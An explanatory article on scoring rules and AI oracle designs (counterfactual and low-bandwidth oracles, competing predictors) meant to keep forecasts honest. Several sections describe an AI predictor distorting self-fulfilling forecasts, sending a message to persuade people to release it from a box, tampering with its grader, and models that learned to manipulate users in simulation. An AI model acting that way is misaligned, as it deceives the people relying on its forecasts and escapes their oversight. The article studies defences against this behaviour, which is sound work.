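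Boeken and colleagues give a solution for a single expert when the user knows that her options aren't close. If every two options differ by more than 0.05 in the average share saved, she can pay the agronomist the share saved plus 0.05 times a strictly proper score between 0 and 1. The score adds at most 0.05, too little to make a worse option attractive, but it still gives him a reason to report the whole distribution for the best one. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, because their rules also have to work when two options are almost equally good.

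The expert may also have a stake in the decision. In the earlier example, he expects 0.36 from the pumps and 0.04 from the seed under the quadratic reward, so a commission of more than 0.32 from the seed company would change his advice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with such interests. If the insurer knew the size of the commission, she could deduct it from his reward whenever she chose the seed.

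### Choosing at random

The insurer can get honest forecasts for both options if she sometimes takes the one that looks worse. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper rule exists whenever the user chooses at random and gives every action a positive probability. In the simplest version, the insurer divides the score by the probability she gave to the action she took.

For example, she might roll a ten-sided die and subsidise the better-looking option unless she rolls a 1. She then divides the agronomist's score by 0.9 if she subsidised that option and by 0.1 if she subsidised the other. She therefore scores his forecast for the less promising option only a tenth of the time, but with ten times the weight. Under squared error, he expects −0.24 − 0.16 = −0.40 if he is honest and −0.57 if he reports 0.19 for the pumps to make the seed look better.

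Random choice isn't enough without the division. If the insurer rolled the die but used the ordinary squared-error reward, the predictor would expect −0.232 from an honest report and −0.185 from reporting 0.19 for the pumps. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, showed that this kind of scaling is necessary.

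In another of Chen and Kash's schemes, the user chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the reports for two actions are a and b, she pays 2(a + b) − a² − b² for a success and −a² − b² for a failure. These payments already include the scaling, so the expert's expected reward is the sum of two ordinary quadratic rewards, one for each action. With honest reports of 0.6 and 0.2, the insurer would choose the pumps 75% of the time, and her overall chance of success would be 0.5.

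The ten-sided die lowers her chance of success by less, from 0.6 to 0.56. She could reduce the drop further by choosing the worse option one time in a thousand, but then she would have to multiply its score by 1,000, which has the same drawbacks as a large multiplier for a rare condition.

Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If the list included flooding the valley, the insurer would surely refuse to do it even if the die selected it. An agronomist who knew this could say anything about that action. He could also exaggerate the harm from a good option until she refused to risk that one too. An AI system that has to learn from scored cases would also need an enormous number of them if some actions were very unlikely.

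### Removing the reward for predictability

Hudson's own solution uses two predictors and no randomness. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the other's, and for each option the user believes whichever forecast is more favourable. Suppose both predictors know that the pumps have a 0.6 chance of success. If one reports 0.1 and the other 0.6, the insurer believes the second and chooses the pumps, and under squared error the first predictor's expected score is 0.25 lower than the second's. If both report 0.1, she chooses the seed, but either predictor could then expect to outscore the other by honestly reporting 0.6. Steering her towards the more predictable option doesn't help either predictor, because it would raise both scores equally.

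Hudson proves that the insurer takes the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever neither predictor could gain by changing only its own report. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. If one of them were wrongly optimistic about the seed, the insurer would believe it and choose the wrong option. In a simple simulated environment, training models to compete this way made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

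If the insurer makes the same choice for many districts, she can instead estimate how much of the agronomist's squared error comes from unpredictability and subtract it. Boeken and colleagues suggest a penalty of

(p − q)² − p(1 − p) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of districts that received the chosen option and p is the fraction of them that succeeded. The first term alone would still favour predictable options, because p varies more by chance when the true probability is near 0.5. The second term corrects for this exactly, on average. An honest expert expects a penalty of zero for either option, so he doesn't gain by steering her towards the seed. He doesn't gain by steering her towards the pumps either, so this method removes a reason to lie without giving him a stake in her success.

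### Conditional forecasts and the effects of actions

An honest forecast of the loss given an action can still mislead someone deciding whether to take that action. E[X|pumps] is the average loss over the cases in which the insurer buys pumps, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

Suppose pumps reduce the average loss in a drought from 0.5 to 0.3, while in other years the average loss is 0.1 with or without them. The insurer has a private seasonal forecast and tends to buy pumps when it looks bad, so she buys them in 80% of drought years and 10% of other years. The predictor knows these habits but hasn't seen this year's forecast. If she buys pumps, the probability of a drought is 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds. If she doesn't, it is 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05.

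| | With pumps | Without pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss given her choice | 0.233 | 0.121 |
| Average loss if she made the same choice every year | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The second row shows that pumps reduce the average loss by 0.04. Called-off scores elicit the figures in the first row, which make pumps appear to almost double the losses. The predictor's answers are correct, but they include what her decision reveals about the weather. Statisticians call this *confounding*. It can also make a useless action look helpful.

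Randomising removes the confounding if the insurer follows the die. Her choice then gives the predictor no information about the weather, so the expected loss is 0.14 given pumps and 0.18 without them. She can weight the die towards one option and base the weights on the predictor's reports, because those reports contain nothing the predictor doesn't already know. But the confounding returns if she looks at her seasonal forecast and overrules the die. If she is willing to use the die in only a few districts, she should score the forecasts only in those districts and ask for the expected loss given that the die selected pumps.

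She could also show the predictor her seasonal forecast before it reports, or ignore the seasonal forecast and decide by the predictor's reports alone. Boeken and colleagues analyze a user who always takes the action with the best forecast. They assume no confounding, so a conditional forecast in their analysis describes the effect of the action. But if she decides by the reports alone, the predictor again has no reason to be honest about the option she will reject.

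Armstrong draws the same distinction in *True answers from AI miraculous hypotheses*. He had described his search for the message with the highest E[X|Y=y] as asking which message an AI would choose if it could set Y by magic. He then notes that this description is informal, because the calculation finds the message the AI would be happiest to learn had been printed. The two can differ if the message is evidence about something else, such as a hidden being that cares about X.

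One of Armstrong's examples tests an AI that claims it has no wish to leave its box. A random process prints a single bit, and a 1 unlocks the box. If X measures how well the AI's own goals are satisfied, the questioner can compare E[X|1] with E[X|0] to see whether the AI would benefit from being released. Since chance decides the bit, the difference should reflect the effect of unlocking the box. But the process must have a real chance of printing a 1 and releasing the AI. Armstrong noted the same difficulty with asking whether an AI would want to start a nuclear war. The questioner could make the dangerous bit so unlikely that she felt safe, but then miraculous explanations for its being printed might dominate the answer.

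## When the report changes the outcome

An agronomist who compares pumps with seed influences events only through the insurer's choice between them, but a published forecast can influence thousands of people at once. Suppose the insurer publishes the predictor's probability, q, that the district will run short of animal feed this winter. Farmers who read a high figure buy early and hoard, which makes a shortage more likely. Suppose the probability of a shortage is then 0.2 + 0.5q.

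A published forecast of 0.1 then makes the true probability 0.25, and a forecast of 0.9 makes it 0.65. Only a forecast of 0.4 stays accurate after farmers read it, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Mathematicians call such a forecast a *fixed point*. If the predictor knows how farmers will react, 0.4 is its only honest forecast.

A reward-maximising predictor will give a different report. Under the quadratic reward, its expected reward is 2q(0.2 + 0.5q) − q². The q² terms cancel and leave 0.4q, so its best report is 1. If the reward is negative squared error, the probability of a shortage, 0.2 + 0.5q, is also subtracted (X² equals X for a yes-or-no question). This leaves −0.2 − 0.1q, so the best report is 0.

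| Reward | Expected reward for 0.4 | Best report | Expected reward for it | True probability then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.16 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Squared-error | −0.24 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | −0.673 | 0.18 | −0.638 | 0.29 |

All three rules are strictly proper, but each leads to a different false report. Under the quadratic reward, an honest forecaster earns more when the event is likely, so the predictor exaggerates the risk to cause a shortage. Under squared error, an honest forecaster earns more when the outcome is predictable, so the predictor plays down the risk to keep the farmers calm. The two rewards differ only by an X² term, which doesn't change the best report unless the report can affect X.

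Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules has assumed the same.

### How far the best report strays

Let f(q) be the probability of the event after the insurer publishes q. Under the rule built from a convex curve g, the predictor expects g(q) + (f(q) − q)g'(q). If it raises its report slightly, this changes at the rate

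w(q)(f(q) − q) + f'(q)g'(q),

where w(q) is the rule's weight at q and f'(q) measures how strongly the event responds to the report. The first term pulls the report towards the truth. The second is the predictor's gain from changing the event itself. At an accurate report the first term is zero, so the predictor gains by moving away from it unless the second term happens to be zero too. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms balance, and the error is

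q − f(q) = f'(q) · g'(q) / w(q).

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this problem for any number of outcomes. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes what it predicts. They prove that for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some way for the report to influence the outcome that makes that probability the only accurate report but gives a different report a higher expected score. This can happen even when readers react so weakly that any change in the report causes a smaller change in the true probability.

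These counterexamples are not rare. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider smooth patterns of influence drawn at random and find that, under mild conditions, the chance that an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best one is zero.

They then bound the error using the strength of the influence and the shape of the rule. For squared error on a yes-or-no question, the report can be wrong by at most half the slope of f. In the feed example the slope is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. If the slope is always below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most the bound divided by 1 minus the slope. That limit is 0.5 here, and the actual distance is 0.4. The logarithmic reward has a smaller maximum error, about 0.22 times the slope.

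In their simulations of yes-or-no questions with linear influence, some cases reached these bounds for every slope up to 0.5. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence. Over 948 runs under the quadratic score, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the accurate report, in straight-line distance between the lists of five probabilities. These are toy models, and real readers won't respond linearly, but the errors are large enough to matter to someone pricing insurance.

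### A rule with a smaller error

Given the error formula, one remedy is to choose g so that g'(q) is always small compared with w(q), which leaves the predictor little to gain by moving the event. The exponential curve g(q) = e^(Kq)/K has this property for large K, because g'(q)/w(q) is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the best report in the feed example is 0.42, and the true probability is 0.41. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided she knows a limit on the strength of the influence.

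The drawback is a very uneven incentive. With K = 50, the rule penalizes a small error near 0.6 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An insurer would have to offer a human expert millions of dollars to be careful in one part of the scale and a few cents in another. An AI system trained this way might become accurate only where errors were heavily penalized.

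This remedy fails with three or more outcomes. For any proper rule, some influence of a given strength produces an error at least roughly proportional to that strength. So if the insurer publishes a forecast for several bins of losses, she can't make the distortion negligible by choosing a different proper rule.

### More than one accurate report, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability that a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. With the reader response assumed in this example, three forecasts are accurate once published, namely 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

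Even a predictor that published only accurate reports would prefer some of these to others. The quadratic rule gives them rewards of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the predictor would report 0.9 and probably cause the bank to fail. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well. An honest forecast can still do harm, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that ideally a very capable system wouldn't think about how to influence the world at all.

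The distortion comes from choosing the report and its consequences together. A trainer can avoid this by holding the true probability fixed while adjusting the report, then updating the probability and repeating. In the feed example, suppose she publishes 0, observes shortages 20% of the time, and publishes 0.2 next. Her next forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. The simple learner that moves its number a tenth of the way towards each outcome would also settle around 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures, including repeated retraining and prediction markets in which no trader has much weight, lead to accurate or nearly accurate reports under suitable conditions.

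Which fixed point these procedures reach depends on where they start, not on which would score better. In the bank example, retraining leads to 0.1 from a forecast slightly below 0.6 and to 0.9 from one slightly above. The bank's survival would then depend on where training happened to start, though at least no system would be optimizing for its collapse.

Sometimes no accurate report exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% therefore leads to a 90% risk, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% risk. Under ordinary training, the forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximised its score would report exactly 70%, and these patients would get no extra care. Its expected squared-error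 reward is −0.13 at 70% and −0.41 just above.

Hudson lists ways the problem could still arise in a model trained only on historical records, even though its reports didn't affect those records. The model might search for the report with the highest expected score, or it might learn to pursue good scores in training and continue to do so when its reports affect the outcome. Developers might also select among finished models by their results, or build powerful systems by a method other than the usual small corrections to a model.

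### Scoring only the reports that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose cutting the link between the report and the outcome in the cases that count. They call the resulting system a *counterfactual oracle*. It works as follows:

1. The predictor writes its report to a store that nobody can read yet.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the report. The chance of this is small, say 1 in 100.
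3. If the device erases the report, no person ever sees it. An automatic grader keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, takes its value from a source that the designers chose in advance, and computes the reward. The episode then ends.
4. If the device doesn't erase the report, the predictor gets a reward of zero and the designers shut it down. Only then does anyone read the report.

Let E be the event of an erasure. The reward is I_E · S(q, X), a called-off score with erasure as the condition, so the predictor expects

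P(E) · E[S(q, X)|E].

After an erasure, nobody has read the report, so the distribution of X is the same whatever the report was. The predictor therefore faces a fixed expectation, E[X|E], and by the same tangent argument, its best report is that expectation. With an ordinary condition, the expectation might not be fixed, because the report could still change X in the scored cases.

Suppose farmers who see no forecast behave as if they had read a forecast of 0, so the probability of a feed shortage is 0.2. With a 1% chance of erasure, the predictor's expected quadratic reward for reporting q is 0.01 × (0.4q − q²), which is highest at q = 0.2. The predictor no longer gains by reporting 1, because a report can cause a panic only if people read it, and reports that people read earn zero.

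Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the system for a much more dangerous predictor. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message would persuade its readers to release it. They also assume that escape would earn it the highest possible reward under an ordinary reward scheme, so it would send that message. Under the erasure design, the message can work only if someone reads it, and by then the episode has already ended with a reward of zero. If the device erases the message, the AI has only made a bad forecast.

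The argument depends on several conditions:

- **Erasure must be independent of the outcome.** If a power cut triggers the device and also spoils the stored feed, E[X|E] will be higher than the risk in a normal winter.
- **The report must not affect the chance of erasure.** If this chance were 0.01 × (1 + q), the predictor could raise its expected reward by reporting about 0.216 instead of 0.2.
- **The report must stay hidden.** Even a technician who glances at it could start a rumour.
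- **The grader must be beyond the predictor's influence.** A predictor that could alter the recorded outcome would have no need to forecast it.
- **The predictor must care only about the current episode.** Otherwise it might use the reports that people do read to make later questions easier.

The small chance of erasure also weakens the incentive, as any rare condition does.

### An experiment with 26 companies

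To show what such a predictor learns, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its only input was which company to forecast. If they erased the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If they published it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if they publish a forecast of 6.

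The network learned only from the erased forecasts. Its average squared error fell to zero on those, but not on published forecasts. Under the rule, once the network forecasts the undisturbed profit perfectly, the profit after publication is 1.3 times the forecast, so each published forecast is too low by 30% of its own value. The average squared error over the 26 companies should therefore settle at about 19.1, equivalent to a typical error of about 4.4 on profits that run from 0 to 32.5.

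A network trained on published cases would have learned different forecasts. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A predictor that maximised the quadratic reward on published forecasts would instead forecast the largest profit allowed, because a higher forecast always earns more. The erasure-trained network's forecast of 6 would be wrong if it were published, but its training gives it no incentive to influence the company's profit.

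### What the hidden-report answer is good for

The forecast of 0.2 that the insurer reads is the probability of a feed shortage in a winter when nobody sees the forecast. It is the right number for her if she uses it privately to set premiums and this doesn't affect the farmers. If she publishes it, the true probability becomes 0.3. She could publish 0.4 instead if she knew how farmers react, but the forecast doesn't include that information.

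The distinction matters most for warnings, and it doesn't matter for questions that the report hardly affects, such as the weather. Suppose an outbreak of cattle disease has a probability of 0.8 if nobody sees a forecast, and 0.8 − 0.6q if officials publish a forecast of q and farmers take precautions. The only accurate public forecast is 0.5. But an official deciding whether precautions are worthwhile needs to know the risk without them, which a counterfactual oracle reports as 0.8. If she publishes that figure, the probability falls to 0.32. Anyone who judged the forecast only by cases where it was published would call it alarmist, even though it lowered the risk by prompting precautions.

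The design can't answer questions about things that happen only because someone read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors test the treatment only after reading an encouraging report, they won't test it when the report is erased, and the grader will have no result to score the report against. The doctors therefore have to test the treatment every time a report is erased.

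Erasure also puts people at risk, because the officials would receive no warning in one outbreak in a hundred. They couldn't exempt the worst outbreaks without changing what the predictor is forecasting.

### Asking someone else after an erasure

When the device erases a report, the insurer still wants an answer and may be tempted to ask another predictor, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. Suppose she asks a second system of the same design and publishes its report of 0.2 unless that is erased too. Given that the first report is erased, the probability of a shortage is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.299. If the first system predicts that she will do this, it will report 0.299 instead of 0.2, and its score will depend on a forecast that people read.

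The insurer can prevent this by leaving a question unanswered when the device erases the report on it. If she wants several answers, she can ask all the questions in one episode, with a single erasure that covers every report, and add up the scores. She could also reward the first system only when the device erases both reports, but at these rates that would happen once in 10,000 cases.

She has less control over other people's predictors. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the stock market. When one group's device erases a report, the other groups' reports are still public, so each system learns from a world that the others have influenced.

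The feed example shows the effect with just two systems. Suppose farmers respond to the average of the forecasts they see, so when one system's report is missing, they respond to the other's. If we ignore the rare cases where both reports are erased, each system's best report is 0.2 plus half of the other's report, so both settle on 0.4, which in this case is the accurate public forecast. In the bank example, the same process could settle on 0.9 and sustain a run that nobody would have started without the forecasts. Groups could avoid this by sharing one random device that erases all their reports together, but they would first have to know about one another and agree to cooperate.

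### Ordinary training with the cases chosen late

Dai argues that in machine learning, the design is a form of supervised learning, in which a trainer corrects a model's outputs against known answers. Erasing a report means selecting that case for training. The trainer selects cases at random, as when an insurer inspects a random tenth of her districts, but only after the model has given its report on each case. The training also never stops, so the model can adjust as the world changes. The report must not influence whoever records the outcome, a condition that people usually take for granted in supervised learning.

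Selecting cases late guarantees that a model that behaves well on the selected cases also behaves well on the others, as long as it can't predict which ones the trainer will select. The selected cases then can't differ from the rest in any way the model could notice. Dai quotes this argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a similar scheme under another name. The guarantee covers the model's choice of report but not what people do after reading it, which is why the network in the 26-company experiment was accurate only in the erased cases.

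The proposal seems less exotic on this reading, but problems remain. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their designs as "both safe and useful", which Dai considers wrong or misleading. A model may perform badly while it adjusts to a change in the world, and people will be reading most of its reports during that time. It might also predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control the scoring, and give reports that serve this future grader. Finally, training might produce a model that has some other goal and merely happened to score well.

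### Can the predictor tamper with the grader?

Dai originally argued that an automatic comparison between a stored number and a recorded outcome would be too simple to manipulate. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the predictor. A sufficiently capable system could look for ways to change what the machine computes, so the designers would again be relying on containment that the system has an incentive to break.

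Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller than when people read a report before scoring it, but conceded that training alone can't rule it out. One model might try to minimise the true distance between its report and the outcome, while another tries to minimise the number the grader computes. They would behave identically in every training case where no tampering occurs, so no one could tell them apart by their scores.

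Even the model that cares about the true distance could reduce it by escaping and changing the outcome. Dai concluded that the designers need a model that behaves as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it has some. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to produce one.

### Influence from one episode to the next

Whether the predictor meets the requirement to care only about the current episode depends partly on the training method. Suppose the model's published March report unsettles the feed market and makes April's question easier. If the trainer corrects the model using an erased report from April, the correction depends on how that report compares with April's outcome and gives no direct credit to the March report. Repeated small corrections of this kind therefore don't, by themselves, favour models that plan ahead.

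Other training methods do favour models that influence the outcomes they are scored on. One commenter imagined a trainer who keeps a model unchanged after every success and replaces it with a random one after every failure. A model that survives this for a long time probably acts in ways that also secure its later successes. The same applies if a company runs several models for a year and keeps the one with the best record. A model that used its public reports to make events predictable could win, even if the company scored only reports that nobody had read.

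Evan Hubinger calls the resulting trait *non-myopia*. In the same discussion, he argued that it could appear even under standard training, because a system that optimizes its performance in general may be simpler than one that stops at an artificial boundary. Dai thought that small corrections would probably remove the trait from a system trained on single forecasts. They didn't settle the question, which is about how training works rather than about scoring rules.

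The design gives a reward of zero to any report that people read. This is harmless for a maximiser that accounts for the rule, but a learner could wrongly treat the zeros as evidence about its forecasts. It is safer for the trainer to skip the update for those reports, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did with their network.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read the answer but restricts what it can be. The designers write a list of answers they consider safe, and the AI picks one, so it can't send a long message that persuades its readers to release it. For example, the AI might name which of 26 companies will have the best-performing stock next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward that falls evenly from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

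The answer can still influence the outcome. If naming a company sends its stock to the top, the AI can name any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the AI says anything. A recommendation may raise a company's stock without causing a problem if the company would have come first anyway.

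Scoring some answers requires a comparison. If the AI names the most promising research project and the questioner funds only that project, she won't know whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the AI for the difference between the two projects' results.

A questioner also can't safely get a longer answer just by dividing it among several systems. Suppose she trusts any message of up to five bits, but her question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten bits. If she asks two systems for five bits each and can only score them together, each could supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, she has to check and reward the first half before she asks for the second.

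### Making predictors compete

The erasure design prevents the report from influencing the cases that are scored. Competition can instead remove the predictor's reason to use that influence. Suppose the insurer asks two predictors about the feed shortage and publishes the average of their reports. She gives each one its own quadratic reward minus the other's. If both report 0.4, neither can gain by changing its report. A predictor that raised its report would make a shortage more likely, but this would add equally to both quadratic rewards, and its forecast would be less accurate than its rival's. A single predictor given the quadratic reward would have reported 1.

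The competing predictors give 0.4, the forecast that is accurate once it is public, while the counterfactual oracle gives 0.2, the probability when no one sees the forecast. With competition, the insurer also doesn't have to hide any reports, so it can score every case. But the public forecast can still influence people, and if there are several fixed points, the predictors could settle on a bad one.

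Hudson deals with influence by asking for a separate forecast for each way the user might respond. If a forecast changes events only through people's response, a forecast that takes the response as given can't change its own outcome. In the intensive care example, the hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and without it. This brings back the incentive to steer the decision, in this case towards withholding extra care, because outcomes are easier to predict when 90% of patients die than when 20% do.

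Joint scoring removes this incentive, as it did when the insurer chose between pumps and seed. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can make honesty optimal whatever the user prefers. Ordinary scoring is therefore unlikely to produce an honest system by luck.

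The method also has to work for long lists of options, because a forecast can influence any detail that an option leaves open. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still affect what she orders there. Hudson shows that the user can split the full list in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat with that half. For 1,000 options this takes about ten comparisons. The user can reduce this to one comparison by first asking a separate predictor which option she will end up choosing, and then having the competing predictors compare that option with all the rest.

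### What joint scoring assumes

Hudson's proofs require predictors that know the true probabilities and a user who sticks to her decision rule. Sticking to it may be hard if two predictors disagree, because believing only the more favourable forecast means ignoring half the information. She can average the forecasts instead, but the proof then covers only the case of two predictors and a user whose preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition.

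These rules still give predictors no strict incentive to be honest about the options the user rejects. She could create that incentive by choosing an option on which the predictors disagree whenever such an option exists. This works perfectly when everyone knows the truth, but with any noise in the forecasts, she ends up choosing almost at random. A better method is to randomise among the options she would be willing to take. With competing predictors, this gets her honest forecasts for all of those options without risking a catastrophic one. With a single predictor, she would have to give every option some chance of being chosen.

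Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts according to those preferences. The training let each model learn from how its forecasts affected the user's choice, so that it would become manipulative if the reward allowed it.

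Without competition, the model's forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate because it steered the user towards predictable actions. Its accuracy over all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The trend reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by making sure that the user never chose it.

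Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both prevented the model from becoming manipulative, and the user's results kept improving.

A further test started from a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competing against an identical copy corrected it about as well as training that ignored the effect of forecasts on the user's choice. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster than that training and ended with better accuracy and better results for the user. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped by giving the more accurate predictor an incentive to get its action chosen. This is mild evidence that the method tolerates some difference between predictors,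 although the proofs don't cover that case. Hudson suggests next studying predictors with different information, and environments built on real data.
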